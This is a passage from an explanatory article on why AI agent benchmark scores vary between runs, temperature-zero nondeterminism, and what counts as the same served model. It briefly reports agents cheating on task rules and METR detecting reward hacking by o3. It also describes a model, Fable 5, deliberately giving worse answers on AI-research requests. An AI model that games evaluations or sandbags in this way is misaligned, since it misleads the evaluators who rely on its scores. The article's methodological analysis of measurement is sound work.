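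The six pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095, while the median standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, so the score depended less on the pairing than on which run one looked at. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took three runs from each of two pairings on the same model and compared the averages, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the pairings were equal. A planned upgrade to a larger model had a clearer effect, raising the score by 0.0091, about seven standard errors, but comparing one run of each model still favoured the smaller one 28% of the time.

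These figures are for one task, so they shouldn't be applied to a benchmark of 500 tasks, where much of the randomness averages out. They are more useful to a team that wants to use an agent on one job of its own. The runs also don't measure how well the results generalize. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

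Scores can also be fairly stable, especially when a strong model takes a test it has nearly solved. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8%, plus or minus 1.8 points, over five runs on 50 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. This spread is no smaller than the one on SWE-bench Verified, but it comes from a tenth as many tasks. If a model had a 90.8% chance of passing each of 50 pass-or-fail tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. A smaller spread would be expected if Astra solves most of the tasks every time, and OSWorld's partial credit reduces it further.

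Even so, the best models on this test are too close to rank. Astra scored 91.6% at its "xhigh" effort setting, only 0.8 points higher than at low effort. If the 1.8 points are a standard deviation and apply to both settings, confirming that gap would take about 80 runs at each.

### How many runs a comparison needs

That number comes from a formula that is easy to derive. Suppose a tester runs each of two agents n times, the standard deviation between runs is σ for both, and the true gap between them is d. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error of the difference. To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester should announce a difference only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real gap to pass that line 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors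 larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives about

n = 16σ² / d²

runs of each agent. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number for the smallest, median and largest standard deviation that they measured:

| Gap to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
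| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

At the median standard deviation, a tester needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Even with that many runs, the tester will miss a real gain of that size one time in five. These run counts are for detecting a difference on these 500 tasks. More runs alone can't show whether the better agent would also win on another 500, which is a question about generalized accuracy.

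Repeated runs can be expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 once on CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long computer tasks, at about $4,000, so nine runs would cost about $36,000. Testers can save money by using fewer tasks. For OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues picked 50 of the 295 tasks and kept the ranking of agents nearly the same as on the full benchmark. This worked less well on the harder OSWorld2, where they had to keep 52 of 63 tasks. The Network advises independent testers to balance the number of tasks and trials against their budget, but it says whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice is an open research question.

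NIST and Princeton University disagree somewhat about how firmly to require repeated runs. NIST's draft guidance on automated tests lets testers choose the number of trials per item. Princeton's comment on the draft argues that this is too weak and that several runs should be a basic requirement, and it uses five per task. For agents, Princeton's position is better, because a single run gives no estimate of the variation between runs, which every later comparison needs. Five runs may not be enough, though, because the number needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. They calculated that detecting the largest gap they found between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each, and they warn that even this figure is optimistic because they picked the gap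 after seeing the data.

### When two scores agree

Checking whether the error bars of two scores overlap is a common but poor test of agreement, and it can fail in both directions. Suppose two agents score 60.0% and 63.3%, each with a standard error of 1 point. Their 95% intervals are 58.0% to 62.0% and 61.3% to 65.3%, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √2, or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 6.1 points. That excludes zero, so by the usual standard the two scores differ. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two error bars together, which overstates the uncertainty of the difference, because it's unlikely that one score is too low and the other too high by the full amount at once.

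The opposite failure happens with little data. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to attack. One checkpoint (a model's weights at one point in training) finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one finished 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, at about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare counts this small. It assumes that the checkpoint made no difference, so the 9 successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. Under that assumption, the first checkpoint would get 3 or fewer successes 18.5% of the time. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.37, so a gap of this size would not be unusual if the two checkpoints were equally good. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the same with a larger sample.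 One model failed 12 of 156 runs and another failed 6 of 156, which gave a p-value of 0.22, and they declined to call the first model less reliable.

Concluding that the two checkpoints are equally good would be just as wrong. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to 60 points better, so a large improvement fits the data at least as well as no improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

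A good criterion for a successful replication has to be able to return "agrees", "disagrees" and "not enough data". An equivalence test can do this. Before collecting any data, the replicator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. After the runs, the replicator computes an interval for the difference between the new average and the old one. If the whole interval is inside the margin, the scores agree, and if the whole interval is outside it, they disagree. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the replicator needs more runs. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval here, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring agreement at 5%. A 95% interval is stricter.)

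Take model M again, for which the developer reported 62% after ten runs that scored from 60% to 64%. That range fits a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Suppose an outsider repeats the test with the same standard deviation and gets an average of 61%:

| Outsider's runs | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4.1 to +2.1 | Not enough data | Not enough data |
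| 3 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Agrees | Not enough data |
| 10 | −2.2 to +0.2 | Agrees | Not enough data |
| 50 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Agrees | Agrees |

In the last row, the interval excludes zero, so there is probably a small real difference between the two tests. If any detectable difference counted as a failed replication, this one would fail, and more runs would make that outcome more likely, whereas with a margin they bring the outsider closer to a correct answer. If the outsider had averaged 53% over ten runs, the interval would be −10.2 to −7.8 points, and the replication would clearly have failed.

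The margin has to be chosen before the results are known, because nearly any result can pass with a margin chosen afterwards. It also has to suit the claim. A margin of three points may be reasonable for a score of 62%, but if a model gives a harmful response to 1% of requests, the same margin would count a rate of 4% as the same result. For rare failures it makes more sense to set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring that the rate has not doubled.

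Joshi's rule for Regent Chess only required the interval to lie above zero. This tests whether the model still does worse than even guessing, but testing whether the deficit is as large as before would require a margin.

### At least one success, every success, and the best run

Testers who have several runs can also report something other than the average, such as pass@k, for which one success in k attempts is enough, or pass^k, for which all k have to succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them by counting. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, then for that task

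pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Say that an agent solved a task in 4 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the runs, and 20 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. Only 4 of the 120 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 3%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. These are the results for k = 5, with the example of 500 tasks from above for comparison:

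| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example with 100 uncertain tasks | 60.0% | 69.4% | 50.6% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold, temperature 1 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold, temperature 0.2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The two real agents solve many tasks only some of the time, so DeepSWE-preview could correctly be described as solving more than half of the benchmark or less than a sixth of it.

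Which figure is relevant depends on whether a failed attempt hurts the person using the model. Someone who wants an agent to issue refunds needs it to work every time, so pass^k is closer to what they need. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. On the cyber range, a checkpoint with a 30% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would almost always do so. The difference between the two checkpoints, which ten attempts each couldn't establish, may therefore matter little when an attacker can keep trying.

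Pass@k doesn't always refer to independent attempts. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports a pass@2 in which an agent that fails a web-development task gets a second attempt after seeing the errors from the first. GLM-5's pass rate rose from 25.0% on the first attempt to 44.5% within two. Part of that gain comes from luck and part from the model using the error messages, so a replicator who ran two independent attempts would probably get a lower number.

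Reporting the best run is harder to defend than pass@k, which combines attempts task by task and makes the number of attempts explicit. A developer who reports the best run runs the whole benchmark several times and publishes only the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, the best of five is 1.16 above and the best of ten is 1.54 above. At Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs overstates the score by 2.3 points on average. This is larger than many of the gains that developers announce, and users won't benefit from it, because the next run will on average score at the mean.

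The same arithmetic shows that selective reporting can explain only a small gap. Suppose the developer of model M ran benchmark B thirty times and published only the ten best. On 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of a run's score can't exceed 2.2 points, and the ten best of thirty runs average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. The published 62% would therefore be, on average, at most about 2.4 points too high. An outsider who got 53% should look for another cause, such as a difference in the scaffold or the model.

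Keeping the best of several attempts is reasonable when the result can be reused, like the programs the agent writes in the flight-delay study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of three attempts on one set of flights and scored it on another. This raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 they gained by switching to the larger model. A developer who compared the best of three attempts with a new model against a single attempt with the old one could report about twice the improvement due to the model.

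Picking the best run also favours runs that cheated. Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of the study broke the task's rules, for example by training the program on data that the agent was allowed to use only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Without the ten, the best score dropped from 0.8293 to 0.7695, while the spread between the pairings' averages barely changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a similar finding by METR, which detected reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. Counting those seven as successes would have put o3 well beyond the human experts.

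## Why temperature zero does not return the same answer twice

At a temperature of zero a model makes no random draw, so the same request should return the same answer every time. In practice the answers still differ, even when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware. The arithmetic behind the model's scores for possible next words gives slightly different results depending on how many other requests the computer is handling.

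### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that keeps three digits would add 1230 and 23.4, get 1253.4 and store 1250. This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

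The order of additions matters because the computer rounds after each one. The exact sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 is 101.2. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds them from left to right gets 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 as it is added. If it adds the first two and the last two separately, it gets 100 and 0.8, which add up to 100.8 and round to 101. Real processors work in binary, but they round in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

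Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once, and the software chooses the order that keeps the chip busiest. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example with two processor cores. If the chip receives one row of four numbers, it splits the row between the cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it receives four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would give 101 when processed alone and 100 when processed with three other rows.

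Servers process requests in groups, called batches, because this is much faster than handling them one by one. New requests join the batch and finished ones leave it between tokens, so its size depends on other customers' requests.

A difference in the last digits usually has no effect, because the highest score stays the highest, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny numerical change puts "butter" ahead, and the model then continues a different recipe.

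In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after such a flip. They sent 350 requests one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, then repeated them under a load that made the server batch them. The two versions of each 512-token answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. But once one token differed, most pairs diverged again almost at once.

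Long outputs are therefore much more likely than short ones to change between runs. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary rate, that one token in 5,000 is close enough to a tie to flip. A 500-token answer would then have about a 10% chance of changing, and an agent's 20,000-token output would have about a 98% chance.

For an agent, one early flip can decide the whole task, as it did in the two attempts to add a method in Django. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out office work in business software, reports that an agent that commits to a bad approach can spend 50 steps on it and have too few left to recover. Scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications. Those differences came from random sampling, but an agent that chooses a bad approach because of a rounding error can run out of steps in the same way.

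### The older explanation

The usual explanation used to be that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions can change from one run to the next.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts that this happens in some GPU programs but rejects it as the cause here. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The calculation that turns text into scores also typically contains no unordered additions, because programmers can avoid them with almost no loss of speed. Each core can add up whole rows by itself if there are enough rows, and otherwise the software can split a row into pieces and combine their sums in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues agree that the programs in this calculation don't use unordered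 additions.

A server that received the same set of requests twice would therefore return the same answers. But each user controls only one of those requests, and the rest of the traffic is random to that user. The same applies to servers that use other kinds of chip. This correction matters in practice because programmers can choose to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, whereas a race between threads sounds unavoidable to testers.

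Batch size isn't the only thing that can change the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that answers at temperature zero also change with the number of GPUs a model is split across. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe another cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Requests in the same batch can compete for those parts, so other people's text can affect which parts a token goes through.

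### One question, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large downloadable model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader wouldn't have marked either down. This first split produced only two of the 80 distinct answers, so the other 78 must have come from later splits.

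The company then replaced the software's addition routines with batch-invariant versions, which always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In the example with two cores, this would mean always computing (a + b) + (c + d), even when whole rows would be faster. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This experiment used one prompt and one model, and the number of distinct answers probably depends on the server's load and the length of the text. It also didn't measure whether the variation changes test scores. Verma's measurements suggest the variation can change a lot of text but barely affect scores. However, Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which accuracy at temperature zero differed by ten points or more between runs, so a tester can't assume the effect is small without measuring it.

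### What serving software offers

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now have a mode that makes answers independent of the batch, but users have to switch it on.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page, still described the mode as a beta feature in late November 2026. It lists the models on which the developers have verified the mode, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and the supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. In SGLang, the mode at first worked only for models without mixture-of-experts routing, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model. It can also repeat answers at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and the same seed then always produces the same answer.

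These modes are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the announcement of the SGLang mode, recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The measured costs vary a lot with the model, the load and the version of the software:

| Measurement | What was compared | Cost of identical answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before improvements) |
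| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, three lengths of text | 34% longer on average, with a range of 24% to 46% |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needs a repeatable answer | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three large models under several kinds of load | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

In Gond and colleagues' test, one customer's request for a repeatable answer slowed down ten other customers who didn't want one. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes it in small stretches with a fixed order of additions, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

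Zhao and colleagues instead keep the normal fast arithmetic and make every batch the same size. Their system reads each new prompt separately, then fills the empty places in the batch with dummy tokens, up to 256. This more than doubled the overall speed of the batch-invariant mode for all three models. It suits large test runs, in which the batch is nearly full, but wastes most of the computation when only a few requests are active. The guarantee holds only on the same hardware and software, with the model split across the same number of GPUs. They tested it on 32 prompts per model with answers of at most 8 tokens, which is short given that Thinking Machines Lab's answers first diverged at the 103rd token. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, so it could detect a rounding difference that didn't change the text.

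Customers of a commercial service can't enable any of this themselves. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" answers.

### An audit of commercial services

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, September 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of how this affects a customer. Zhu and Zhang set out to study whether a language model can judge from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem if the final answer will be right. Before collecting data, they fixed the thresholds the model had to meet to count as a reliable instrument. It failed in both of their campaigns, so they never got to the original question.

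In the first campaign, the judge gave a probability that each of four candidate solutions to each problem was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the candidates by these probabilities, repeated the measurement and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of 0.90 and got 0.400. The probabilities changed by a median of only 0.007, but in about 84% of the problems the four candidates were either all right or all wrong, so the judge gave them almost the same probability and their order was close to arbitrary. More data wouldn't have helped, since the rankings failed the threshold in all 500 attempts of a simulation with 500 answers per measurement, or 748,000 requests in total.

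(An earlier version of this test had a different flaw. The judge answered A or B, and swapping which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse the ranking.)

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten candidates in a single answer at temperature zero. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 such requests and repeated them byte for byte at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. In half of the 22 changed rankings, two neighbours swapped places and nothing else changed. The top candidate was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, so even rare flips change many rankings. If Zhu and Zhang had chosen the measure after seeing the results, they could have reported the judge as almost perfectly stable.

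Everything software engineers normally check was in order. The provider answered all 100 replayed requests in the correct format and returned the same model name and other details with its answers on both days.

The audit's 52,988 request attempts are the total for both campaigns, including failed requests and abandoned tests. As Zhu and Zhang acknowledge, the next-day result rests on 100 pairs of answers, so quoting the larger number as its sample size overstates the evidence.

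They first called the change "overnight drift", which suggests that something happened to the model between the two days. To test this, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days and compared every pair of rounds. They later repeated this over five days, on services from four providers, and on a server of their own:

| Comparison | Identical rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Two rounds on the same day (median) | 80.5% |
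| Two rounds on different days (median) | 80.0% |
| Five-day repeat, same day and different days (medians) | 81.5% and 81.0% |
| DeepSeek, same day (median) | 87.9% |
| OpenAI, same day (median) | 85.0% |
| Qwen, same day (median) | 77.5% |
| Mistral, same day (median) | 74.0% |
| Own server with the batch-invariant mode, no other load | 98.7% |
| The same server with eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

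Waiting a day made no measurable difference, so Zhu and Zhang withdrew the name. Getting a different answer to the same request the next day does not by itself show that the provider has changed the model, because on these services about one ranking in five would have changed within the same afternoon.

All four providers fell well short of 99%. The percentages don't show which model judges best, because Zhu and Zhang compared each model only with itself and chose models of different strength.

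The results from their own server are less encouraging than Thinking Machines Lab's. They ran a downloadable model on vLLM with the batch-invariant mode on, and 1.28% of the rankings still changed when the server was otherwise idle. Under load, 10.75% changed. These figures exclude answers with malformed rankings. Counting those as disagreements lowers the agreement to 92.8% on the idle server and 83.0% under load.

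*Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report by Yang, In and Zhang (2025), found that none of the small models it tested gave batch-invariant results with vLLM's first version of the method. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with its own software, so the difference may come from how vLLM implemented the method at the time. The report's tests were preliminary and didn't include the model for which vLLM's developers had claimed success, but testers should still check vLLM's version under realistic load before relying on it. Zhu and Zhang say that a server's fixed weights and settings, the strictest of the three levels of model identity they propose, don't guarantee identical answers either.

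In a test on their own server, load alone produced about as much disagreement as they found on commercial services. They don't claim that load is the cause there, because outsiders can't see how the providers batch requests.

One group did the audit, using one family of arithmetic problems and one prompt template, and most of the detailed analysis concerns a single Qwen model. Zhu and Zhang admit that their problems were a worst case, because the candidates were often nearly tied and an exact ranking of ten is about the most fragile answer one could ask for. A judge choosing between a good essay and a bad one would probably be much more stable. The self-hosted test involved one model, one type of GPU and one level of load.

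The replay rates may not be a good estimate for other uses, but the method is easy to copy. The next-day replay cost 0.30 yuan, about four US cents, so testers can measure how stable their own judge is before they set a threshold for it. Zhu and Zhang also simulated combining several rankings into one as a remedy. Two combined rankings agreed exactly 94% of the time when each used three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine.

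### Whether auditors need identical answers

Supporters of exact repeatability want it because it would make disputes easy to settle. If a developer and an auditor disagree about what a model answered, either can resend the request and compare. *EigenAI* (2026), a developer's own paper about a service with verifiable answers, argues that without exact repetition such disputes end in "probabilistic agreement". *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes calculating with whole numbers to avoid rounding differences, so that anyone with a reference copy could check an untrusted server. Checking means redoing the calculation, so in practice it would be limited to spot checks. The paper shows only that honest machines agree with the reference, not that the method would catch a dishonest one.

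Joshi and colleagues argue against making exact repetition the goal. A single fixed answer hides the others the model might have given. This matters especially for safety, because a rare dangerous answer may appear only after many draws. The fixed answer is also arbitrary. A batch-invariant server would give the same biography of Feynman every time, but the order of additions that produces it is no more correct than any other.

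Testing at temperature zero can also give a result that doesn't describe normal use, even if that result is perfectly repeatable. With Bjarnason and colleagues' nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at the temperature its developer suggests, but only 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 scored nearly the same at both settings.

This is a good argument against testing with one answer per question at temperature zero, but a weaker one against exact repetition. By using seeds, a tester can sample many answers and still make each one repeatable. For example, the tester can ask a question 1,000 times at the normal temperature, with seeds from 1 to 1,000, and publish the seeds. The answers show how often the model does something dangerous, and an auditor with the same system can regenerate every one of them. Joshi and colleagues call exact repetition "extremely valuable"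 for debugging and certain scientific audits. They object to making it the default, and they are right, because it slows the system down. Offering it as an option for audits would cause much less slowdown, since a provider could run it on a separate server.

Auditors can also get useful evidence from inexact replay. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the auditor has a trusted copy of the model and the seed that the provider used. The copy reads the provider's answer and, at each position, computes which token it would have chosen next. Since it always continues from the provider's text, one mismatched token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, and more than 98% of tokens match. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the provider proves that its calculation stayed within an allowed distance of a reference model. Exact reproduction is possible on a single well-controlled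 server, as the 1,000 identical answers show, but *IMMACULATE*'s claim that it is infeasible is reasonable for a large service that runs on several types of chip.

Outsiders can already use Karvonen and colleagues' method on models with published weights by sending requests at temperature zero, which requires no seed. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the trusted copy for them or give an independent auditor access to the weights.

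## What counts as the same model

An auditor who had a closed model's weights could check whether the provider runs them. The auditor still wouldn't know whether customers get the model described in the developer's system card, because the provider can change other parts of the service at any time. Anyone who wants to replicate a score has to decide which of these parts must match.

### The layers of a served system

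| Layer | Example of a change | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Can be large | Can be large |
| Numerical precision | The provider rounds the weights to save memory | Small if the rounding is fine, larger if it is coarse | Probably similar, but hard to detect for rare failures |
| Serving software | A host puts a lower limit on the length of answers | Can be very large | Can make the model look safer |
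| System prompt | The provider adds safety instructions | Usually small on simple tests | Can be large |
| Safety filters | A classifier starts to block questions about viruses | Large on the blocked subjects, none elsewhere | Large |
| Routing between models | A different model answers some of the requests | Large if the tests include those requests | Large if the tests include those requests |
| Alias | The provider points the name to a new snapshot | Can be large | Can be large |

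Providers can quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips. A format with 4 bits per weight allows only 16 different values, so a weight of 0.736 might have to become 0.75. Unlike the rounding in long sums, which changes with the size of the batch, quantization shifts the model's scores in the same way every time, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the effect.

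The serving software also builds the model's input text, using a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. An outdated template puts that text in a format the model wasn't trained on.

The system prompt matters most for safety scores. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's chat website, improved how the model handled such requests. A programmer who uses the same model without those instructions should expect the worse result.

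Any behavior can change when a provider points an alias at a different version of a model. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, complained that OpenAI had announced an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT with only a tweet. OpenAI promised better instruction-following, better coding and "fewer emojis", but gave no measurements that a tester could use to judge whether an older score still applied.

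### The same weights at fifteen hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies offer to run it for customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested how much the choice of company matters. It ran several open models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond through different companies, kept everything else the same, and averaged four runs for each pairing of model and company.

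One of the models was GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, it was tested on 15 hosting services and scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Every question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Chance can't explain the gap, because the average of four runs at 80% has a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points.

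Much of the gap probably comes from answers that never arrived in full. Some hosts rejected requests when they got too many, and Epoch AI retried each rejected request up to three times before counting the question as wrong. Mancer and AtlasCloud sometimes returned empty or cut-off answers. Others cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. A model that would get 80% of questions right scores 40% if half of its answers are lost.

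Even the host's name doesn't fully identify the system tested. Epoch AI sent some requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many hosts. For another open model, GPT-OSS 120B, the chosen reasoning effort didn't reach Amazon's service correctly, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. Fireworks did well with GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI called it directly, but it was also among the hosts that returned errors and cut-off answers through OpenRouter.

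The request format can matter as much as the host. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer.

Counting lost answers as wrong makes sense for someone choosing a host, because customers lose those answers too, but it gives the wrong result for someone checking the developer's claim about the weights. Epoch AI doesn't use this rule for the scores it normally publishes. It instead makes sure no errors remain except in pathological cases.

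Lost answers make a model look safer than it is. If a host returned nothing for half of a set of harmful requests, the measured rate of harmful responses would fall by about half.

It is partly an assumption that all the hosts used the same weights, because a host may have quantized them without saying so. Epoch AI notes that there are ways to detect this, but they require a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings such as the seed, which not all hosts offer.

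Epoch AI also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6 than at serving older models such as Qwen3, which fits a pattern of bugs at release that the hosts later fix. Outsiders who try to replicate a score in the first weeks after release, when interest is highest, are therefore the most likely to get one that is too low.

### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and has since released a 5.2 pair. The two 5.1 models differ only in their safeguards. For cybersecurity, a probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. The probe and this second model together determine whether to block an exchange. If they block it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces.

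Anthropic found that these classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber capability tests. Fable's results were therefore nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic published cyber capability scores only for Mythos, with the safeguards off. In one test, which involved turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.

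An outsider who repeated the Firefox test on Fable 5.1 would mostly be testing Opus 4.8. A much lower score would not show whether the 98% was accurate, even though Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Few outsiders could run the test on Mythos 5.1 itself, since Anthropic said at release that vetted cybersecurity users would get it "in the near future". For general benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, Anthropic's summary table has a single column for both names.

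The previous pair had a safeguard that would be harder to notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 declined requests about security, biology and chemistry, but gave deliberately worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI. A tester can count refusals in a transcript, but may mistake a deliberately worse answer for the work of a less capable model. A replication of an AI-research score on Fable 5 could therefore fail without any sign of the cause.

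### One name for two models

ARC Prize is a nonprofit whose ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), it reported that OpenAI's new o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of 100 puzzles with 6 attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle and about 172 times as much computing power, the model solved 87.5%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort the model returned 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

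OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. ARC Prize lists five differences:

- OpenAI had used a different underlying model for the December test.
- The released o3 could also process images.
- The released o3 had less computing power available for each answer.
- OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and had not trained the released one directly on ARC-AGI.
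- OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these contributed. Both sets of scores can be accurate, but a reader who saw "o3 scored 75.7%" in December and bought access to "o3" in April got a different version. ARC Prize now calls the December version "o3-preview".

At high effort, the released o3 got 82% of its answers right, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. These were probably the easier ones, since the quickest answers tended to be the most accurate and lower-effort models did worse on the puzzles it left unanswered. The 82% could easily have misled someone into thinking that the December score had replicated. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

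Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a similar case from April 2025, though this time the weights were public. On the LMArena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In its announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta promised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio with an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 there, putting Maverick in second place. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that the publicly available version was a different one, without the same tuning for conversation.

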